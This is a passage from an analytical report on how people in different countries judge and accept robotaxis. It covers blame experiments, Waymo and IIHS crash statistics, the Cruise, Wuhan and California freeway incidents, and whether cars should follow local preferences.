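*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found a pattern much like the made-up one, though in a mine rather than on a road. In the experiment's scenario, a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can stop it by opening a chute, but this will kill another worker. Participants said whether opening the chute was permissible, learned what the repairman or robot did, and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

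| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement | 19% | 25% |
| Opening the chute is permissible for a human | 40% | 57% |
| Opening the chute is permissible for a robot | 51% | 55% |
| Average blame, human and robot together | 26.6 | 36.5 |

Americans gave about ten points more blame overall than Japanese participants. Across both countries, people blamed the human and the robot about equally for opening the chute, but they gave 23.7 points of blame to a robot that did nothing and 14.3 to a human who did nothing. This gap did not differ clearly between Japan and the United States. An earlier experiment with 503 people in Japan found a similar gap, 30.4 for the robot and 22.0 for the human, in a version where the robot could switch the train to another track.

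Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can imagine why a human would be reluctant to kill someone, and forgive that reluctance, but can't imagine a robot feeling it. If so, the difference in blame comes from leniency towards humans, not hostility to robots. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The comparison between the countries is less precise than the word "parallel" in the paper's title suggests. Estimated from the sample sizes and typical spreads, the margin of error on the difference in extra blame between the countries is about nine points, almost as large as the extra blame itself. The American result would not have been statistically significant on its own. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were Mechanical Turk workers with an average age of 37, so some of the ten-point difference in overall blame may reflect age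 or occupation.

The blame figures also leave out everyone who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement. Some of these people blamed its designers instead, and a company would want to know how many people would blame a robotaxi's designers after a crash.

Kneer and Christen asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to rate, from 1 to 7, the causal and moral responsibility of a general and the pilot under the general's command. In the scenario, the general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot, either a human or an artificial intelligence, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead.

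In all three countries, people considered the artificial pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and the general more responsible when the pilot was artificial. The total responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general hardly changed. Participants divided responsibility between the machine and the general, leaving no "responsibility gap". Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines create such gaps, in which nobody can justly take the blame because no human controlled the outcome.

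Here people were more lenient towards the machine, the reverse of what Franklin and colleagues found for driving mistakes. Among other differences, the pilot here commits a war crime on purpose, and participants also judge the person who sent it. Measured in standard deviations, the reduction in the pilot's responsibility was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but the test for differences between countries narrowly missed statistical significance. With about 50 people per version in each country, the experiment could have detected only large national differences.

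### China, South Korea and what nobody has compared

*Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which a total of 2,668 participants judged the occupant of a vehicle that had injured a pedestrian. The occupant was the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them was driving, but participants held the occupants of both driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The result was the same in China and South Korea. According to the paper's abstract, participants expected these occupants to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control over the driving.

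This is the most useful cross-national result for a robotaxi company because it concerns the customers. Passengers in Seoul or Wuhan could face criticism from friends or strangers for a crash they could not have prevented. It is unknown whether passengers in London would face as much, as there seems to be no study comparing responses to the same autonomous-vehicle crash in a Western country and in China or South Korea.

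Research on how people judge one another suggests that blame after a crash may differ between countries. In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Canadians held a woman responsible for harm if she had a malicious goal in mind at the time, even if she then caused the harm by accident. Chinese participants held her responsible if she acted with awareness and control, even if she wasn't thinking of the goal at that moment. An autonomous vehicle controls its movements but has no wish to hurt anyone. If people apply the same standards to machines, Chinese observers might blame the vehicle more readily than Canadians would, but the experiments did not test this.

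The newest studies do not compare countries either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked native English speakers in Britain and the United States about a bank-account hack involving a human user and an AI system. It measured causality, blame and foreseeability separately, and a study of vehicle crashes could do the same.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. The answers hardly changed for emergency driving. Most chose the crew even though the survey specified that the crew would not have to operate the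 wheel or pedals, and in practice the crew might be treating a patient. These respondents may have been applying a professional norm that other people in Japan don't share.

The cross-national experiments on machines described here cover five countries, all fairly industrialised and none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Neither Komatsu and colleagues nor Kneer and Christen asked about blame for a victim. This omission matters for cars because some autonomous-vehicle experts interviewed for *All things equal* said that pedestrians who jaywalk bear part of the responsibility. People may be less inclined to say so in Britain, where jaywalking is legal.

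### Preparing for a crash

A company can use these findings to prepare for the aftermath of a crash. If a human has to take over, the car should give enough warning for an inattentive person to regain awareness. If it can't, the company shouldn't describe that person as the safeguard. One Himeji staff member would refuse to switch on the automation if drivers might be held responsible for its crashes. A robotaxi company should tell passengers and the public that passengers have no duty to watch the road.

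So that people can divide blame fairly, a crash report should state what the car detected and when, what it did, and how many seconds any human had to respond. In *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts on autonomous vehicles, some of whom would accept or even prefer a machine's decision if they could trace how it was made. An explanation may also reduce blame by showing that the situation was difficult, since Franklin and colleagues found that people are more lenient in such cases. Companies therefore have an incentive to claim that every crash happened in a difficult situation, so they should release the recordings that support their account.

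Komatsu and colleagues suggest future research on how a robot's explanation affects blame, and none of the experiments above tested an apology. Before launch, a company could test both by giving half of a local sample a bare account of a crash and the other half the same account with an explanation or an apology. Until it has the results, having a named executive apologise seems safer than having the car do so.

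Giving the car a personality could have mixed effects. When Mayer and colleagues called the driving system "Alina", its average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.11, which closed about half the gap with human drivers. But Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which people blamed an AI more when they thought its mind was more human-like. If a friendly name did protect the company's reputation, it might do so by shifting blame to a machine that can't compensate anyone.

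### Why blame is a poor guide to safe driving

Programming a robot to minimise the blame it receives would sometimes make it more dangerous. In the mine experiment, people gave the robot about 42 points of blame for opening the chute, which killed one person, and 24 for doing nothing, which killed four.

The same problem can arise with ordinary software faults. Suppose a company has time to fix only one of two faults before the next update. The first causes two crashes a year in simple situations, and the second causes three equally serious crashes in complex ones. The average blame ratings from Franklin and colleagues are 73 for a crash in a simple situation and 47 for one in a complex situation, so the first fault produces $2 \times 73 = 146$ points of blame a year and the second $3 \times 47 = 141$. A company trying to minimise blame would fix the first fault, even though the second causes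 more crashes.

A company might keep a human behind the wheel who rarely has time to intervene, because people would then blame the human. People rate blame for single crashes, so their ratings don't show how often a car crashes. The company needs injury and crash rates to choose between driving behaviours, even when it expects the safer choice to attract more criticism.

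## Learning from cities where robotaxis operate

Crash and injury rates exist only for places where cars already drive themselves in public. Records from those places also include events that the surveys of willingness to ride did not cover. In 2026, a hundred driverless taxis stopped at once on main roads in Wuhan, and a robotaxi drove into roadworks in California. After each event, robotaxis disappeared from some roads for weeks or months.

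### What operators and officials can record

| Record | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | Whether people will pay to use the cars | A few regular customers can account for most of them |
| Repeat use | Whether people come back after a first ride | Discounts also bring people back |
| Crashes per distance | How dangerous the cars are | The rate depends on the roads and on what counts as a crash |
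| Complaints | What annoys residents and other drivers | Most annoyed people never complain |
| Vandalism | Hostility towards the cars | The attackers may be angry about something else |
| Conflicts with emergency services | Whether the cars obstruct ambulances, fire crews and police | Nobody has to report a delay as a crash |
| Permits granted or withdrawn | What officials will tolerate | Officials also respond to news coverage and industrial policy |

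Robotaxi companies tend to publish ride totals but not figures on repeat use. Baidu (2026) reported that Apollo Go, China's largest robotaxi service, had provided more than 20 million rides by February 2026, but that total doesn't show how many people took them.

Vandalism needs equally careful interpretation. In an article for Fortune's Chinese edition, Gioino (2026) reports that people protesting against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles wrecked and burned at least six Waymo cars in June 2025. The protesters said the cars' cameras supplied footage to the police. A company can therefore learn something from the fires about attitudes to surveillance, but very little about attitudes to driving style.

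Conflicts with emergency services are the easiest to miss. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that delays like this rarely appear in federal crash data.

### Who publishes what

American companies must report crashes to the federal road-safety agency, but no national rule makes them report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars, also publishes yearly test mileage. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million miles for the year to November 2025. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and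 Transit* describes broader reporting requirements that the state has since adopted. The new rules also require driverless cars to leave an area when officials close it to them in an emergency.

In China, Baidu publishes how many rides its robotaxis give, which cities they serve and how far they drive. By the middle of 2026 they had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, according to the newspaper Consumer Daily (2026). That is about 150 million miles, more than half of Waymo's total, and enough for a good estimate of how often the cars injure people. In November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit that robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports the claim without crash counts or a human benchmark, so outsiders can't check it.

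Baidu also runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai, but the distance it announces is a total for 30 cities worldwide, so it can't be used to study the Gulf separately. Operators in Europe and Japan have less data to publish, because no European city had a fully driverless service by October 2026 and Waymo's cars in Tokyo have had human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will at least require the government to monitor and report on how authorised vehicles perform.

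### Waymo's record in five American cities

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over that distance. Waymo's cars had three, which is 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, including 93% fewer that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

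The results for each city matter more to anyone planning a launch abroad.

| Crashes with any injury, per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |

The injury crash rate of human drivers varies more than threefold between these cities, while Waymo's varies much less. San Francisco shows the largest reduction mainly because its human drivers have so many crashes. In a city where human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only a third.

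Waymo designed this comparison itself, and two of its choices raise the human figures. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adds an estimate of the missing ones. This correction is reasonable. Without it, the human average would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

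*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial contact during those years, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from 1,692 records, which left 736, and judged that only 22% of these would have been reported. Raw counts, such as the 927 crashes that the California State Assembly says autonomous-vehicle companies reported in 12 months, therefore consist mostly of minor scrapes.

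Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% for San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis now shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. They also use different benchmarks, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. That comparison understates Waymo's safety if its cars spend most of their time in the busiest districts, and it would overstate the safety of a company that chose quiet suburbs. Readers of a foreign operator's record therefore need to know which streets its cars use before they can interpret the percentage.

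None of these cities gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in Munich in January. The figures also exclude freeways.

Engineers can also learn from the crashes that remain. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle, the type it has reduced least. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. How often they are hit from behind depends partly on how closely local drivers follow and whether those drivers expect the car to brake when it does. A braking style that works in Phoenix could therefore cause more collisions in a city where drivers leave smaller gaps.

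### Why deaths can't settle the question yet

Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly below the American average. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would be expected to cause

$271.3 \times \dfrac{1}{100} \approx 2.7$

deaths in 271.3 million miles. Deaths arrive irregularly, so the actual number could easily be one or five. By the same formula as in the section on acceptable risk, the chance of seeing none at all is about $e^{-2.7}$, or 7%.

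| Distance driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 271 million miles (Waymo to June 2026) | 2.7 | 7% |
| 50 million miles (the IIHS study) | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5 million miles (a new fleet abroad) | 0.05 | 95% |

Meeting the usual standard of 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo has driven in total. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough.

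A new robotaxi fleet abroad has driven too few miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Over 5 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 95% chance of recording no deaths, and a fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 78% chance. If an operator in Dubai or London truthfully announces "no deaths in our first year", that will not show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

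Comparing injury crashes takes fewer miles. At the human rate in Waymo's five cities, 5 million miles would produce about 19 crashes with injuries, and Waymo's own rate would produce about three. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Over half a million miles, the expected numbers are about two and zero, which are too few to tell the two rates apart. Collision Repair Mag notes that the IIHS result for Austin, 4% more crashes than human drivers, came from only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, that distance produces between two and three crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result by over 40 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

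### California's freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents around Phoenix and San Francisco and a recall of about 4,000 cars. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

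In November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV banned the company's cars from California's freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

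The safety figures could not have predicted this, because they leave out freeways and count only crashes, so they miss a car that drives past road workers without touching anyone. The ban doesn't contradict those figures, since a car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still misread a line of cones. The DMV seems to have been most concerned by the repetition, and pointed out that it had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one misses a closure sign, the next may miss it too, whereas a second human driver would probably see it. Cones, signs and flagmen also look different in each country, so roadworks are one of the first things to test in a new country.

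### The Cruise crash

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise's first public accounts of the crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car started moving again. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

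Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, because dragging an injured person is a serious failure. But another driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise kept operating until officials learned what it had left out. Its competitors kept their permits. Cruise's safety data could not help it once regulators stopped believing what it told them.

### The Wuhan failure

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Baidu's robotaxis began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, according to a police notice reported by TechNode (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, The Express Tribune (2026) reported the next day, while Carscoops (2026), drawing on Nikkei Asia, puts the number at around 200. Several cars ran into them from behind, but the police reported no injuries.

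One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on a raised section of the ring road (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, and customer service didn't answer. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Baidu offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about $3) each.

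Baidu has not publicly explained the cause, and three accounts are in circulation:

- The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system.
- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. The news site ifeng (2026) states this as fact, and adds that the lost connection triggered a built-in rule to stop on the spot.
- An unnamed source quoted by Carscoops said that Baidu's engineers had sent a command telling the cars to stop and collect data.

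Why the cars stopped matters to anyone writing a behavioural specification. If they lost their connection, they need a better rule for driving without one. China has since drafted a mandatory standard that covers this. If engineers stopped them by mistake, the company needs to limit how many cars one command can reach.

Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The Cruise car in San Francisco did this while a woman was underneath it. Neither stopping in place nor leaving the lane is always safe, so the car first has to determine whether anyone is in its way and what is coming up behind.

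Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits throughout China. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that this was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu. Companies with existing permits could keep operating, and Pony.ai did so in four cities. The government told eight firms to inspect their own systems. An industry-wide review ended in late June, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had gradually begun issuing permits again. By early August people in three outer districts of Wuhan could order Baidu's cars again, according to ifeng.

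### How the two countries reacted

California acted against one company at a time, gave a public reason and, in Waymo's case, said what would end the ban. Chinese authorities held up new permits for the whole industry over one company's failure. A Wuhan official promised in April that the city would publish its findings, but Consumer Daily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Baidu had updated its terms of service, which now list network failures and hacking among the known risks a passenger accepts by ordering a ride.

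Chinese cities also act against individual companies. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by the bike-hire firm Hellobike hit two people in Zhuzhou and trapped one of them underneath. The city then suspended the service, and the AI Incident Database lists it as still suspended.

These cases don't show that Chinese officials are stricter or that the Chinese public forgives more quickly, because a hundred cars blocking a city's main roads is a different event from three cars entering a building site. Permit decisions are good evidence of what a company must do to keep operating, but they are a weak guide to what residents think because they also depend on things other than public tolerance. In its July article, The Star interpreted the return of permits partly as a sign that Beijing wants to compete with the United States in robotaxis. An American official facing angry voters could also ban a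 car that the crash data supports. After the IIHS study appeared, the head of an association of state road-safety officials warned in Smart Cities Dive against "overreactions caused by a single viral video".

The press was critical in both countries. Wang, writing in a Shanghai news outlet, faulted Baidu for its slow response and lack of backup systems. The public's reaction in Wuhan is harder to judge, because most of the evidence is online posts and interviews with stranded passengers. Baidu has not announced what share of Wuhan's regular riders came back in August, which would be the most useful figure.

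### Whether people change their minds

The surveys described so far can't show whether living with robotaxis changes people's attitudes. The TBD National Center compared riders with people who had never ridden, and Khan's surveys in Hiroshima had no comparison city.

A proper test needs surveys in two similar cities, before and after robotaxis arrive in one of them. With made-up figures:

| Comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars | Before | A year later | Change |
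|---|---|---|---|
| City with robotaxis | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Similar city without them | 32% | 40% | +8 |

Opinion in the second city improved by 8 points anyway, perhaps because of the news, so living with the cars accounts for the remaining $15 - 8 = 7$ points. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, the margin of error on that figure is about six points, so the study would only just detect the effect, and smaller samples would probably miss it. It would help to question the same people twice, and to report separately the answers of people who never ride, because they have to put up with the cars without using them.

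Exposure could also make people less accepting. Teoh and colleagues write that the 2018 Uber crash and the Cruise crash reduced public confidence. Residents of a city with robotaxis are the most likely to see or experience a failure in person, such as being stuck on a flyover in Wuhan for two hours.

Companies usually open one district at a time, which would make such a study cheap. Residents of districts still waiting can serve as the comparison group if researchers survey everyone before the first cars arrive.

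### Launches outside the United States and China

| Place | What is running or planned |
|---|---|
| London | Uber and Wayve carry passengers with a human driver at the wheel. Waymo is testing with specialists in the driver's seat. Baidu began road tests in July 2026 and aims to open to the public in 2027. |
| Tokyo | Drivers from the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu have been gathering data in Waymo's cars since April 2025. |
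| Munich | Uber and the Chinese firm Momenta announced in 2025 that they would begin tests in 2026. |
| Gulf | Baidu runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai. WeRide, another Chinese firm, started one with Uber in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. |

Of these places, only the Gulf has paying passengers in cars without a driver. It is an unusually favourable place to start, because the Emirates had one of the largest shares of people in the World Risk Poll who would feel safe in such a car. High ridership in Dubai would therefore be weak evidence of demand in Tokyo, where conditions and opinions differ.

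London may produce the most informative record. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu is testing there with both Uber and Lyft's European subsidiary, so cars running software from China, the United States and Britain will encounter the same cyclists and roadworks. If the authorities required every company to publish its mileage by district, along with its injuries, blocked ambulances and stranded cars, Londoners could compare the three directly. American cities still can't make that comparison, because only Waymo publishes enough data.

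## Which country differences a machine should follow

After a company has learned what people in a country prefer, by surveying them and studying their streets, it still has to decide whether its cars should follow those preferences. Suppose reliable polls find that 70% of people in a country want self-driving cars to spare a business executive rather than a homeless person, and that 70% expect cars to follow one another at a gap of one second. Adapting the following distance seems sensible, but programming the cars to favour executives seems wrong, even though the majorities are equal.

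### From what people prefer to what is right

Philosophers call it the naturalistic fallacy to infer that something is right merely because people do it or approve of it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate it with the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion makes a moral claim that the premise doesn't contain. An argument from a survey has the same gap until someone adds line 2:

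1. Most people in this country want cars to do X.
2. Cars ought to do what most people in the country want.
3. Therefore cars ought to do X in this country.

A survey can support only line 1. Kim and colleagues consider a broader version of line 2, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people actually show. They reject it because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. A designer could remove the bad preferences, but would need a moral principle to recognise them, which the survey can't provide.

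The designers of the Moral Machine left race and ethnicity out of their dilemmas. Kim and colleagues call this an ethical choice and complain that nobody evaluated the remaining preferences. Anyone who thinks a car shouldn't act on racial preferences, however popular they are, rejects the general rule that machines should follow the preferences common in a country. That rule may still hold for some kinds of behaviour.

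### Reasons to follow local preferences

One reason to follow local preferences is consent. Krügel argues that citizens should have a say in how cars distribute risk because they are the people who take part in traffic. A pedestrian in Jakarta can't avoid robotaxis the way she can avoid a ski slope, and nobody can ask her permission each time one passes. Asking the city's residents what they would accept is the nearest practical substitute. It is imperfect because residents who disagree with the majority still face the risk.

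Another reason to follow country differences is democratic legitimacy. If the public doesn't choose how autonomous cars behave, engineers in California or Beijing will, and they may never walk on the streets where the cars drive. Krügel's dissertation summarises an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that the behaviour of autonomous vehicles is a political matter. People are unlikely to agree on the right action in a trolley problem, so a society needs a policy that most of them can accept despite their disagreement. Different societies may reach different compromises. But this is much more a reason to leave the decision to parliaments and regulators, who have to defend it in public, than to a company relying on survey results.

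The strongest reason for a machine to follow a country difference is coordination. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but a car that kept right in London would soon cause a fatal crash. The moral principle that a car shouldn't endanger people by doing something they can't foresee is the same in every country. Local observation only shows what people there foresee, so relying on it doesn't commit the naturalistic fallacy. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend using ethical principles to set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them.

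### Reasons to refuse

Krügel also collects the objections that philosophers have made to using surveys at all:

- John Harris argues that questions of life and death shouldn't depend on people's gut feelings about short stories.
- Sven Nyholm points out that surveys record which option people choose, whereas ethics has to examine the arguments for each option.
- Björn Lundgren warns that the preferences may themselves be bad, for instance racist.
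- Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler doubt that intuitions about artificial cases carry over to real traffic.

Nyholm and Kochupillai's team add that most respondents have little experience of autonomous vehicles and will probably change their minds once they have some.

Several of these objections apply mainly to crash dilemmas and are much weaker against asking people how long a car should wait at a crossing they use every day. Researchers can partly answer Nyholm's objection by letting respondents hear and discuss the arguments before they choose. Inexperience is a real problem, as the change of opinion in Hiroshima within three years suggests, but a company can deal with it by setting a date to ask again.

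Better research doesn't answer Lundgren's objection, because even a perfect survey of a prejudiced country would only record the prejudice more accurately. Majorities are also least reliable when a rule harms a small group. Homeless people are a tiny share of any electorate, so a poll on whether to spare executives over them would give almost the same result even if every homeless person voted no.

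The ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed in 2016 suggested a way to respect everyone equally while still considering how many people are harmed. It observed in its report that programming which lowers every road user's risk by the same amount is in everyone's interest, as long as nobody knows yet who will be in the accident. Even the people it eventually harms had reason to accept it beforehand. Homeless people have no such reason to accept a rule that favours executives, because they know in advance that they will lose by it.

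Country-specific settings also cause difficulty when people or cars cross borders. A tourist who steps off the kerb in Seoul doesn't know which settings apply there, and the car can't detect that she is a tourist. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wants any automated vehicle that can cross a border to pass physical tests showing that it recognises the border and adapts. It considers a paperwork audit insufficient, and wants inspectors to check in real driving that the vehicle follows the second country's traffic rules there.

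Awad and colleagues, like other defenders of surveys, reply that the results should inform policy without dictating it. This answers Harris, since nobody is proposing to let gut feelings decide. But these defenders say only that policymakers should consider the results, and policymakers also need to know when to act on them.

### How many people separate rules would satisfy

Suppose countries A and B have equal populations, and option X has 70% support in A and 40% in B. Everyone else wants the alternative.

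| Rule | Satisfied in A | Satisfied in B | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in both countries | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| The alternative in both | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| X in A, the alternative in B | 70% | 60% | 65% |

A separate rule for each country satisfies ten percentage points more people than the best single rule. But 35% of people still live under a rule they oppose, including 40% of people in B, even though the rule there follows the majority view. Adapting a car to each country therefore leaves most of the disagreement in place, because most of it is between people in the same country.

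The gain also depends on measuring opinion in B correctly. If measured support for X there were 48%, separate rules would appear to satisfy 61% of people and a single rule 59%. But true support might be 51%, given the usual margin of error of about three points, and separate rules would then satisfy fewer people than using X everywhere. A company should be reluctant to maintain two versions of a behaviour for a difference this uncertain.

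Visitors reduce the gain slightly. If a tenth of the people on B's roads came from A and held the same mix of opinions as their compatriots, B's rule would satisfy $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 30 = 57$% of the people there. That is still a majority, though visitors are the most likely to misjudge what the car will do.

Counting how many people favour a behaviour gives everyone's preference the same weight, however much each person has at stake. If X is a shorter wait at the kerb, and the 30% in A who oppose it are mostly pedestrians, the majority would save a few seconds per journey while the minority would face more danger. The 65% is a good argument for separate rules only when people on both sides have about as much to lose.

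### Sparing people of higher status

Most people wanted cars to ignore status when researchers gave them that option. But suppose that in one country the preference the Moral Machine found for sparing people of higher status still had 80% support after every improvement to the survey.

The reasons for following local preferences give little support for letting a car rank pedestrians by status. The people who would bear the extra risk have not consented to it, and because they are a minority, a majority vote doesn't count as their consent. Following local preferences wouldn't improve coordination either, because pedestrians don't cross the road differently according to how the car ranks them. If they did respond to the ranking, they might dress to look higher-status, since the car would have to guess their status from their clothes.

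A parliament could still make the rule lawful, if the courts allowed it, but that would not answer the objection that the rule treats some residents' lives as worth less. A company should leave status, sex and ethnicity out of its software in every country, regardless of poll results.

Age is a harder case than homelessness because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favoured the young might lower each person's risk during the years when they have most to lose, and raise it later. People who were already old when the rule began would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit. The public could reasonably debate whether that is fair, but a company shouldn't settle the question with a local setting.

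### Protecting people who cross illegally

A preference for sparing lawful pedestrians could affect three parts of the software, and whether a machine should follow country differences in that preference depends on the part.

A driverless car's software has to predict which pedestrians will step into the road. People cross on red more often in some cities than in others, and a car designed around Tokyo's pedestrians would be slow to react in a city where more people do this. The company should adjust these predictions to local behaviour, using counts of what pedestrians do rather than opinions about what they deserve.

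A self-driving car also has to brake for anyone in its path, and no national attitude to illegal crossing should weaken this. The usual penalty for crossing illegally is a fine, and a car that braked less hard for offenders would add a risk of death, without a trial. Children, drunk people and residents of roads with no crossing nearby would suffer most. The same way of crossing may also be legal in one country and an offence in another, so a Londoner on holiday could lose protection without knowing she had broken the law.

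The remaining question is how to divide danger between someone who broke the rules and someone who didn't. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing a man crossing on red, or brake and steer, with a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing a woman waiting on the pavement. If both lives count equally, minimising expected deaths means steering towards the woman. If the company gives the man's life a weight of 0.8, the weighted risk of staying in the lane falls to 8 in 10,000, below the 9 in 10,000 for steering, so the car stays in its lane.

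Many people would want the car to stay in its lane, and they have a good reason that doesn't involve valuing the man less, which is that the woman is in danger only if the car swerves. The German commission has a similar rule that people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. A company could protect bystanders in every country on that basis, without a national figure for how much offenders' lives are worth. Using such a figure would lead to a different choice only when both people are already in the car's path. With equal weights, the car should then do whatever is most likely to save both people, or one if it can't save both, regardless of who had the green light.

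Public opinion gives little reason to vary this by country, since the Moral Machine's three clusters hardly differed in their preference for lawful pedestrians.

### Following distance in dense traffic

The case for following local custom is strongest for habits such as how much space drivers leave between cars. Suppose drivers in a city travel at 50 km/h and leave a gap of one second, or about 14 metres, but a robotaxi is set to leave two seconds, or about 28 metres. Other drivers keep moving into the space. Each time, the robotaxi brakes to restore its gap and the driver behind has to brake too, so a setting meant to be cautious creates some danger.

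The car can't follow custom all the way down, however. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the gap it needs is

$d = vt + \dfrac{v^2}{2}\left(\dfrac{1}{a} - \dfrac{1}{a_f}\right)$

where $v$ is the speed of both vehicles, $t$ is the delay before the car behind starts to brake, $a$ is how hard it can brake and $a_f$ is how hard the vehicle in front brakes. Take a speed of 13.9 metres per second, braking of 6 m/s² for the robotaxi and 8 m/s² for the vehicle in front. With a delay of half a second, the robotaxi needs $6.9 + 4.0 \approx 11$ metres, or 0.8 seconds. A human driver with a delay of 1.5 seconds would need about 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds.

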